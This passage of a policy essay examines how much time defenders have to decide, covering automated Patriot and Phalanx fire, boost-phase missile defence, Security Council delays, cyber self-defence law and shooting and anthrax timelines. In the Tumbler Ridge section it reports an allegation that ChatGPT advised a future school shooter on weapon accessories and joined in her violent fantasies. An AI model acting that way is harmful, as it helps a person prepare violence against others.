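A warship attacked by a cruise missile has much less time. A missile flying a few metres above the sea comes over the horizon of a ship's radar at roughly 27 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, it arrives 90 seconds later, and a missile three times as fast takes 30 seconds. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied ships, can hit a missile only in about the last kilometre and a half. That gives the gun five seconds to hit the slower missile and less than two to hit the faster one.

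The Phalanx has a mode in which it finds, tracks and fires at targets without a further order. The crew decide beforehand when to switch that mode on, and can switch it off. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires a special senior review for many autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks.

The Patriot, an American ground-based air defence missile system, can also engage targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, but also a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot then bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory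 put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft among the 11 targets shot down.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's signal, was not working. The battery had no proper link to its headquarters, so its crew could not ask anyone with a wider view. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had held their fire, because its flight path was changing.

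The board also found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered the many types in use around the world, when they should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

In the F/A-18's case, the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By then, Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby to avoid another accident. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare and not realising that this would cause the system to fire. It was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

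The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war and judged it a success against missiles. But according to SpaceNews, the board also found that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Identification equipment had performed poorly, and units could not combine data from their own radars with data from other sensors. The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired a handful of ballistic missiles. With so many radars tracking so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

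Adding a person does not by itself solve this problem. The Tornado's crew died because the people operating the battery had been trained to accept the computer's classification and had no independent way to test it. CNAS, a defence think tank in Washington, treats both shoot-downs as warnings for the next generation of autonomous weapons (CNAS, 2017). Someone who watches a reliable system for weeks and then has a minute to contradict it needs considerable expertise and evidence from another source.

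### Golden Dome and the price of thirty seconds

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that President Donald Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would greatly expand its air and missile defences, a programme now called Golden Dome. One of its aims is to use orbiting interceptors to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and slow, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

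The boost phase of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile lasts about three minutes. Satellites need perhaps one minute to detect the launch and work out where the missile is heading, which leaves about two minutes for a person to decide whether to fire an interceptor and for the interceptor to reach the missile.

The longer a defender takes to decide, the more interceptors it needs. An interceptor with speed *v* and flight time *t* can reach targets within a distance of roughly *vt*, so the area it can cover is proportional to *t*². If deciding takes 30 seconds, the flight time falls from 120 seconds to 90, and each interceptor covers (90/120)², or 56 per cent, of its former area, so the defender needs about 1.8 times as many. If deciding takes a minute, it needs four times as many. The three minutes that a judge in Utah typically spends on a warrant application would use up the entire boost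 phase.

The American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence produced a similar result with a much more detailed model. It estimated that countering ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles fired together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors if nobody paused to decide, and about 36,000 if the defenders had 30 seconds to decide. These figures come from outside physicists and describe a hypothetical system, which may differ from what the Pentagon builds.

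Doubts about early interception predate Golden Dome. The Defense Science Board's *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense* (2011), which covered shorter-range missiles and interceptors based on land or at sea, concluded that intercepting a missile before it released its warheads and decoys was not realistic.

A president could avoid the delay by deciding beforehand, for instance by authorising the system during a crisis to fire at anything rising from a particular area of North Korea. The obvious risk is that the system would destroy a rocket carrying a satellite, or a test missile. Advance notice of launches would make that less likely, but not all the major powers give it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China reportedly gave the United States little warning of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July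 2026, and the five permanent members of the Security Council had not all agreed to an American proposal to notify one another of launches.

### When acting without a check is better

A simple rule explains why it can make sense to let a Phalanx gun fire by itself but not a Minuteman missile. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, *L* the loss that acting at once would prevent, and *C* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Suppose checking the alarm always gives the right answer but takes too long to prevent *L*.

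Acting at once does harm only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Checking first does harm only if the alarm is true, so its expected cost is *pL*. Acting at once is better when

(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

Suppose disconnecting an office laptop by mistake costs $50 in lost work, and leaving a real intruder on it for an hour causes $1 million in damage. Disconnecting it is then worthwhile if the chance of a real intruder is above 50/1,000,050, or about 1 in 20,000. Software that isolates a laptop on suspicion is therefore worth having even if nearly all of its alarms are false, although staff would start to complain at a much lower rate of false alarms.

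For a nuclear launch, *C* is the destruction of a country that had not attacked, followed by its retaliation. *L* is much smaller than it first appears, because launching would not save the cities targeted by the incoming warheads. It consists of the Minuteman missiles that would be destroyed in their silos and the damage those missiles could have prevented by hitting weapons the enemy had not yet fired. If *C* is 100 times *L*, the president should launch without waiting only if the alarm is more than 99 per cent certain. At Petrov's 50-50 odds, launching would make sense only if a war started by mistake were no worse than losing the missiles.

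The record gives little reason for such certainty. Kimball counts three more American malfunctions in the months after November 1979, which makes four alarms and no attacks. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short run of cases, puts the chance that the next alarm is real at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. This estimate is crude, since a warning during a war would deserve more belief than one in peacetime, but it is far below 99 per cent.

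According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of prompt launch argue that if a president could not launch in haste, there would have to be time to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president already has the option to wait, that nobody would be likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and that the possibility of a prompt launch helps to deter one. The false alarm of November 1979 raises a problem for the point about ambiguous warnings, because what appeared on the screens was not ambiguous.

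The rule also shows what was wrong with the Patriot's settings. Each kind of alarm needs its own *p*, and the crew needed to know which kind they had. Of the 11 targets that Patriots shot down in 2003, nine were enemy missiles, so *p* was about 82 per cent overall. If losing an aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and an average of 82 per cent seems to justify firing at once. But that figure combines "ballistic missile" alarms, which were usually right, with "anti-radiation missile" alarms, which were probably almost always wrong because their recognition rules were written for weapons that Iraq was not known to be using.

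Several of the rule's assumptions can fail. Waiting may lose only part of *L*, in which case only that part belongs in the formula. A president whose submarines can retaliate tomorrow loses less by waiting than one who has only silos. A check may also be poor. If it catches only a fraction *e* of false alarms, acting at once is better when

*p* > *eC*/(*eC* + *L*)

If *C* is 100 times *L*, waiting for a check that catches every false alarm is justified unless the alarm is at least 99 per cent certain to be real. If the check catches only one false alarm in a hundred, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. An official who approves whatever the screen shows adds delay and prevents few mistakes. The formula therefore favours removing that official, but a nuclear force would do better to improve the check.

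False alarms can also arrive together, as they did on NORAD's screens. If a faulty update made security software disconnect 10,000 laptops at once, the mistake would cost $500,000, compared with $50 for one laptop. With the same $1 million loss at stake, the probability of a real attack needed to justify disconnecting them would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 3. Software that may isolate one machine automatically should therefore have a limit on how many it can isolate before a person checks.

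### What the United States and China have put in writing

Governments have begun to say that people should make the most serious of these decisions. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding text calling for human control and involvement in all actions concerning nuclear weapons. China took part but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

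Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is not binding, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear whether either country had done anything to carry it out.

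Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would forbid a Phalanx to fire by itself at a missile five seconds away, unless switching it on counts as involvement, but the second would allow it.

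The written record does not show which of them the presidents meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control at all times, but does not mention military decisions. On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

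Keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch adds little delay, because the American system already allows time for the president to decide. It would not have prevented the false alarms, which reached people who then had to judge them. Better information in the minutes before a decision would help more, and the United States and China have made some written commitments on this. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published after Xi's visit to Washington that September, lists a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An officer who saw an unexpected launch could then call the other side to ask whether it was a test, but would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

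## The UN Security Council in Korea, Kuwait and Ukraine

When one country attacks another, the UN Security Council can authorise other countries to fight back. It has met within a day of several major attacks. It took three days to agree to use force over Korea in 1950 and almost four months over Kuwait in 1990, and often it can't agree at all.

### How the Council meets and votes

The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month. Under *Chapter I* of the Council's rules of procedure, the president must call a meeting if any member asks for one. Members normally receive the agenda three days ahead, but in urgent cases it can arrive with the notice of the meeting, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a website that updates a standard book on the subject. The president chooses the time after consulting the other members.

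The wait for a Council meeting varies a great deal. A meeting on human rights in North Korea took place 11 working days after ten members had asked for it (Sievers and Daws, *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia*, 2019). Even when Yemen's government requested an "emergency" meeting on 7 July 2026, the Council scheduled it for 13 July (Security Council Report, *Yemen*, 2026). Members can also refuse to hold a meeting. In May 2019 Russia wanted to discuss a Ukrainian language law on the day of the new Ukrainian president's inauguration, and only five members voted to hold the meeting.

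A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains. The veto does not apply to procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting, so no single country can keep an attack off the agenda.

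The Council authorises force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, usually by letting states use "all necessary means". It has no army, so some government still has to send troops after the vote.

### Korea, June 1950

North Korea invaded the South at about 4 a.m. on 25 June 1950, which was 2 p.m. on Saturday 24 June in New York. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, heard about it at about 10 or 11 that night, according to the Truman Library's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1950). At 3 a.m. an American diplomat telephoned the UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, and read out a request for a Security Council meeting (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The Council met at 2 p.m. on Sunday, 24 hours after the invasion began.

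The Security Council had a source of information besides Washington, because the UN already had a commission in Korea with instructions to report anything that might lead to war. The record of the Council's *473rd Meeting* (1950) shows that Secretary-General Trygve Lie heard of the fighting at midnight and cabled the commission, and that its reply reached members before they met. Shortly before 6 p.m. they adopted resolution 82, which called for a ceasefire and a North Korean withdrawal, by nine votes to none.

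| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| News reaches Acheson | 8–9 hours |
| Washington prepares and makes its request | 4–5 hours |
| Council members assemble | 11 hours |
| They debate and vote | just under 4 hours |

With satellites and a video link, the first and third stages might now take minutes. That would cut the 28 hours to about nine.

North Korea ignored the resolution. On 27 June the Council adopted resolution 83, which recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The Council then had eleven members, and the resolution received exactly the seven votes it needed, according to the voting record of the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* (1950). Yugoslavia voted against. The delegates from India and Egypt did not vote because they were still waiting for instructions from their governments. India accepted the resolution two days later.

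The Soviet Union would almost certainly have vetoed it, but had been boycotting the Council since January because China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government, which had lost the civil war to the Communists. The Soviet delegate came back on 1 August, after which the Council could do little about Korea.

On 27 June 1950, before the Council voted on resolution 83, President Harry Truman read congressional leaders a statement that he was about to release to the press, announcing that he had ordered American air and naval forces to support the South (Truman Library's *Notes on Meeting in Cabinet Room at the White House* (1950)). By the time the Council voted, it was 28 June in Korea, the day Seoul fell. The vote helped to bring other countries into the war, but it did not determine when the Americans started fighting.

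### Kuwait, August 1990 to January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait at about 2 a.m. local time on 2 August 1990, when it was early evening in New York. The Council met there roughly ten hours later, soon after 5 a.m., and passed resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded an immediate withdrawal. Fourteen members voted for it, and Yemen did not vote. Four days later the Council imposed sweeping trade sanctions on Iraq.

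The Security Council did not authorise force until 29 November 1990, 119 days after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 678 let states working with Kuwait use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against it, and China abstained. The air campaign began on 17 January, Baghdad time, 168 days after the invasion.

Almost none of this delay was procedural. The Council had passed eleven other resolutions on the crisis before resolution 678, so its members had no trouble meeting. They used the time for sanctions and diplomacy while the United States moved an army into position. President George H. W. Bush announced in November that he was sending enough extra troops for an offensive, and many of them were still arriving in January. The Council deliberately gave Iraq the last 47 days before the deadline as a final chance to withdraw.

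An earlier vote on using force might also have failed. The Soviet Union had long been Iraq's main arms supplier, and the United States needed months of lobbying to win Soviet support.

Iraq controlled Kuwait within about two days, so the Council could not have prevented the conquest even by authorising force on the first morning. A coalition was still able to reverse it by the end of February 1991. People died during the seven months of occupation and others lost everything they owned, but the country could be liberated. A late response can do much less for a hospital if a worm has destroyed the only copy of its records.

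### Ukraine, February 2022

The Council was already meeting when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members had met on the evening of 23 February 2022, New York time, to urge Russia not to attack, and during the meeting President Vladimir Putin announced that he was sending in troops. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's presidency that month.

Two days later, Russia vetoed a resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted for it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on settling it peacefully, which would not cover an authorisation of force. States have also been reluctant to insist on the rule. When Russia vetoed a resolution on Crimea in 2014, no member argued at that meeting that Russia was obliged to abstain,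 according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

The Council's other members then used a procedure from the Korean War. After the Soviet delegate's return in 1950, the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, passed a resolution called Uniting for Peace. It lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours when a veto has stopped the Council from acting. Calling such a session is a procedural decision, so Russia's vote against it on 27 February could not block it. The Assembly met the next day. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

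Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly could not compel it to. The vetoed draft resolution would not have done much more, since it did not authorise force. The United States and its allies had already ruled out sending troops to fight a nuclear power, so they would not have sent any even without the veto.

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran early on Saturday 28 February 2026. Several Council members asked that morning for a meeting, which was set for 4 p.m. in New York, according to Security Council Report's *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026). That was at most 24 and a half hours after the first strikes, counting from the start of 28 February in Iran. The meeting came between four and sixteen hours after the request, about the same delay as in 1950.

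Iran struck back at Israel and several Gulf states and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain drafted a resolution to reopen the strait. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the original draft invoked Chapter VII and allowed "all necessary means", but that France, China and Russia objected. The next version allowed only defensive means. According to PBS, a later one removed the authorisation and only encouraged countries to coordinate their protection of ships. Russia and China vetoed this version on 7 April, 38 days after the first strikes (AFP, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

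### What faster communication can shorten

| | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990 | Ukraine, 2022 | Iran and Hormuz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to first meeting | 24 hours | about 10 hours | already meeting | at most 24½ hours |
| Decision on force | recommended after 3 days | authorised after 119 days | none proposed | dropped from the draft, which members vetoed after 38 days |
| Main obstacle to force | few; the Soviet Union was absent | diplomacy and moving troops | no country willing to fight Russia, and the veto | disagreement among permanent members |

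Some of these delays were procedural. News had to reach New York, diplomats had to travel to a meeting room, and India's delegate had to hear from Delhi. Better communication shortens each of these steps. An AI system that detected an invasion at once and briefed every government in its own language could have saved most of the first day in Korea.

The longer delays occurred because governments that already understood the situation wanted different things. Russia knew the facts when it vetoed the 2022 resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine, so sending it the draft faster would only have brought the veto forward. In the Hormuz case, five weeks of redrafting failed to produce wording that the objectors would accept.

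Fast communication can at least reveal a deadlock sooner. In 2022 the Council's other members turned to the General Assembly just two days after the veto.

### Self-defence before the Council acts

The UN Charter allows a country under attack to defend itself without waiting for a Security Council vote. Article 51 preserves every state's right to self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must immediately tell the Council what it has done. By long-standing custom, the force must also be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

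As with emergency wiretaps in the United States, the Council reviews a claim of self-defence after the force has been used. Its review is much weaker because it has no deadline for ruling and often never rules. On 28 February 2026, Iran wrote to the Council invoking Article 51, while President Donald Trump described the American strikes as a defence against "imminent threats". PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that most members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel.

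Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Opponents point to the word "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", while supporters usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was carrying men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River, seized the boat where it was moored in New York state, set it on fire and cast it adrift above the falls. At least one American was killed.

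In April 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, told the British that to justify the raid on the *Caroline* they would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test the following year and maintained that the raid had met it, though he regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time. The raid fits the test rather badly, because the British commander had watched the *Caroline* make trips across the river during the day and then sent his men out after dark.

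Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" describes a worm like Slammer much better than a steamboat. It even seems to favour an automatic defence, since an official who stops to think evidently had time to deliberate. But Webster also required Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been impractical or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that they could not have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty. A machine that disabled every server on a list in half a second would have trouble meeting that last condition.

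Many governments now read the formula more loosely and consider a threat imminent when the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is still days away. This reading gives officials more time to deliberate, but it also makes it easier for an aggressor to excuse an attack.

### When a cyberattack is an armed attack

Article 51 applies to a cyberattack only if it amounts to an armed attack, and the Charter, written in 1945, does not define the term. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States has never accepted that limit and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

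The most detailed attempt to apply these rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. They judged a cyberattack by its scale and effects. If it killed or seriously injured a number of people, or did significant physical damage, it would be an armed attack, just as a bombing with the same results would be. Stealing data or briefly interrupting a non-essential service would not be an armed attack.

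The lawyers disagreed about the cases in between. Some thought that crashing a major stock exchange could qualify as an armed attack because the losses would be catastrophic, while others insisted on injury or physical damage. They also disagreed about Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that had wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. All of them considered it a use of force, but only some considered it an armed attack, and Iran never claimed that it was one.

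Governments also disagree. France stated in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough for a cyberattack to count as an armed attack. Cuba has objected to applying the right of self-defence to cyberattacks, arguing that this would turn the internet into a battlefield. That dispute contributed to the failure of a round of UN negotiations in 2017.

In practice, the threshold for treating a cyberattack as an armed attack is high. No victim publicly treated WannaCry or NotPetya as one, despite the damage they did. Governments responded with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. When Albania blamed Iran for a destructive attack on its government's computers in 2022, it considered asking its NATO allies for help under their mutual defence clause, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

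Even if a cyberattack clearly crossed the threshold, the victim would need to know who was responsible, and finding out can take months, as it did with WannaCry. If the attack has ended by then and no other is expected, force looks more like retaliation, which the Charter does not permit. Whether Article 51 covers attackers without state backing is also disputed. The best precedent is resolution 1368, passed the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the Council recognised the right of self-defence before anyone had formally established who was responsible.

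The Security Council has never authorised force in response to a cyberattack and has hardly discussed individual attacks. In March 2020 Estonia, Britain and the United States raised one on Georgia behind closed doors, more than four months after it happened. The Council held its first formal debate on cybersecurity in 2021, and in November 2026 it discussed whether efforts to resolve conflicts could keep up with AI and drones, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported.

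Countering most cyberattacks probably doesn't require the Council's permission. Disabling a criminal's server without hurting anyone or breaking equipment probably isn't a use of force under the UN Charter, though it might still violate the sovereignty of the country where the server is located. The Council is also too slow for emergencies like WannaCry, which was largely over in seven hours. The Council took ten hours to meet after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

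The Council could still decide in advance, as it did for piracy, which also moves too fast for a vote on each case. In June 2008, with the consent of Somalia's government, it authorised states to enter Somali waters for six months and use all necessary means against pirates. A warship's captain could then pursue a pirate boat without waiting for a Council vote, and the Council kept renewing versions of the permission until 2022. It could pass a similar resolution for servers that spread a destructive worm. No permanent member backed Somalia's pirates, but some have spies and soldiers who break into foreign computers, and any of those members could veto the resolution.

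## Threats that leave days, months or years

Some attacks take so long to prepare that even the UN Security Council would have time to meet before they began. People may spend months planning a shooting or a biological attack, and spies can hide in a power company's computers for years. They often leave signs that others could act on during that time, but once the attack starts, the police may have only minutes to respond.

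### Shootings that end within five minutes

*A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States* (Blair and Schweit, 2014), an FBI report, covers 160 attacks from 2000 to 2013 in which someone was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place. It leaves out gang and drug violence. Blair and Schweit could establish how long the shooting lasted in only 63 of the attacks. Of those, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 within two.

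Police had a median response time of three minutes in a separate study of attacks from 2000 to 2012, Campus Safety Magazine (2014) reported. That is much faster than for violent crime in general, where American police took ten minutes or more nearly half the time in 2007. But response time is presumably measured from the emergency call, and by then the attacker has already been shooting. Blair and Schweit counted at least 107 attacks, 67 per cent of the total, that ended before the police could confront the attacker. In 37 of them the attacker committed suicide at the scene, and in 21 unarmed people restrained the attacker.

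Police don't need a warrant or a senior officer's approval to enter a building where someone is shooting. During the Columbine school shooting in 1999, officers waited outside for a specialist team. Afterwards, American police forces began training the first officers on the scene to go straight in. The longest part of the response is usually the drive to the scene.

One exception was the 2022 shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Officers reached the corridor within minutes but took more than an hour to enter the classroom where the gunman was. Deciding took by far the longest, even though the officers already had the authority to go in and had been trained to do so.

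### Eight months and two minutes in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. She killed two relatives at home and then went to the secondary school, according to Michigan Public's *Suspect in Canada school shooting was an 18-year-old* (2026). Police received a call from the school at about 2:20 p.m. and arrived within two minutes, according to *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP is the national force and also polices most of the province. Its station is 600 metres from the school, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported.

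The officers went in at once and met gunfire on the stairs. Seconds later the attacker shot herself. CKOM (2026) quotes the police as saying that no other student was hurt after she encountered the officers. Even so, five students and a staff member died. The police did not learn of the killings at the house until 2:47, when a girl alerted a neighbour. Probably no police force could have responded much faster. Before the police arrived, a teacher had barricaded his classroom and the principal had told others to lock their doors, which protected students.

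The first known sign that OpenAI could have acted on came about eight months earlier, in June 2025, when its automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that employees debated whether to tell the police, but that company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

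Depending on the day in June, that left between 225 and 254 days. OpenAI did not need a court's permission to report in that time. Canadian privacy law, for instance, lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Reporting failed because the people with authority to report decided against it. They probably took days at most to decide, and making the same decision in a second would have changed nothing. The same was true when OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026.

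After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. A November report in Mother Jones alleges that in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised her on accessories for a weapon and joined in violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is right, OpenAI also failed to detect later and more serious signs.

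Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already dealt with the attacker over her mental health. Canada's Criminal Code lets police seize weapons from someone who cannot safely have them, either with a judge's warrant or, if waiting for one is impracticable, without it. Even a judge who took weeks would have ruled in time. But three days after the attack, investigators still did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from, so a search of the house in 2025 might have missed it.

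### The trouble with waiting until a threat is imminent

If a company reports only imminent threats, the police lose most of the time they could have used to act carefully. When someone describes an attack in June and carries it out in February, the threat becomes imminent only in the last days, and the company may never see the messages that show this.

OpenAI set its threshold high because most alarming conversations come from harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 10 million of them is planning an attack. If software flags 90 per cent of those 50 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, it flags 45 planners and about 50,000 harmless users, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

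By the rule used earlier for missile warnings, acting on such a flag without checking it makes sense only if a mistaken action would do less than about a thousandth of the harm that a correct one would prevent. A quiet conversation with a parent might meet that test, but sending armed officers to 50,000 homes would not. With months to spare, though, there is time to check each flag before acting. Thirty full-time reviewers spending an hour on each case could get through all 50,000 in a year, starting with the worst.

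OpenAI has moved in this direction. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI may also refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under these criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

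The letter says some of this work took place "several months ago", so OpenAI might have been able to apply the new criteria to its old cases before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. Solomon later said that OpenAI would review cases it had already flagged, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

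Canada's own rules have changed less. Fortune (2026) reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called in February for a national threshold for reporting users to the police. The federal government's answer is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt others, and to direct the user to human help, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the bill was still in committee and that members would turn to amendments in the new year.

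The bill's critics worry about what companies will do with more of their users' conversations. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should disclose more about how they handle such cases instead of sending more of them to the police. The JCCF, an advocacy group, points to unclear duties backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of a company's global revenue in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Such penalties would give companies good reason to report too much, and police could easily miss the 45 reports that matter among 50,000 weak ones a year.

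Finding out what happened has been slow too. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and details of the attacker's conversations. The company did not comply, and the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. By 30 October OpenAI was challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner had then been seeking the documents for about as long as the time between OpenAI's ban and the shooting.

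### The anthrax letters of 2001

A biological attack, unlike a shooting, can harm people days after they are exposed. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that does not normally spread from person to person. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died.

| Date | Event | Days since the first letters |
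|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | postmark on the first known letters | 0 |
| Late September | several people fall ill, and doctors do not yet recognise anthrax | from about 4 |
| 4 October | officials announce the first diagnosis, in Florida | 16 |
| 5 October | the Florida patient, Robert Stevens, dies | 17 |
| 9 October | postmark on the letters to the senators | 21 |
| 15 October | an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opens one of them | 27 |
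| 21 October | officials close the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, and the first of two of its workers dies | 33 |
| 6 August 2008 | the Justice Department publicly identifies Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, as the culprit | almost 7 years |

The delay between infection and illness helps a defender who knows about the exposure. People who inhaled anthrax spores in 2001 typically became ill four to six days later, and antibiotics taken in that time can prevent the disease. Daschle's aide saw powder fall from the envelope, and officials tested it. People in the area promptly began taking antibiotics, and none of them developed anthrax.

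The delay between exposure and illness also hides an attack from defenders who don't already know about it. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, nobody in Florida reported a suspicious powder in time, so the first clear sign was a man already in hospital. He was diagnosed sixteen days after the first letters were postmarked and died a day later. Detection was the longest step before the first death, and no official was waiting for permission to act.

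The Brentwood deaths had a different cause. Health officials mistakenly believed that a sealed envelope would not leak enough spores to endanger postal workers, so they took six days after the letter to Daschle was opened to close the sorting centre it had passed through on its way to the Senate. The Postal Service could have closed its own building on the first day, so faster legal approval would not have shortened the delay.

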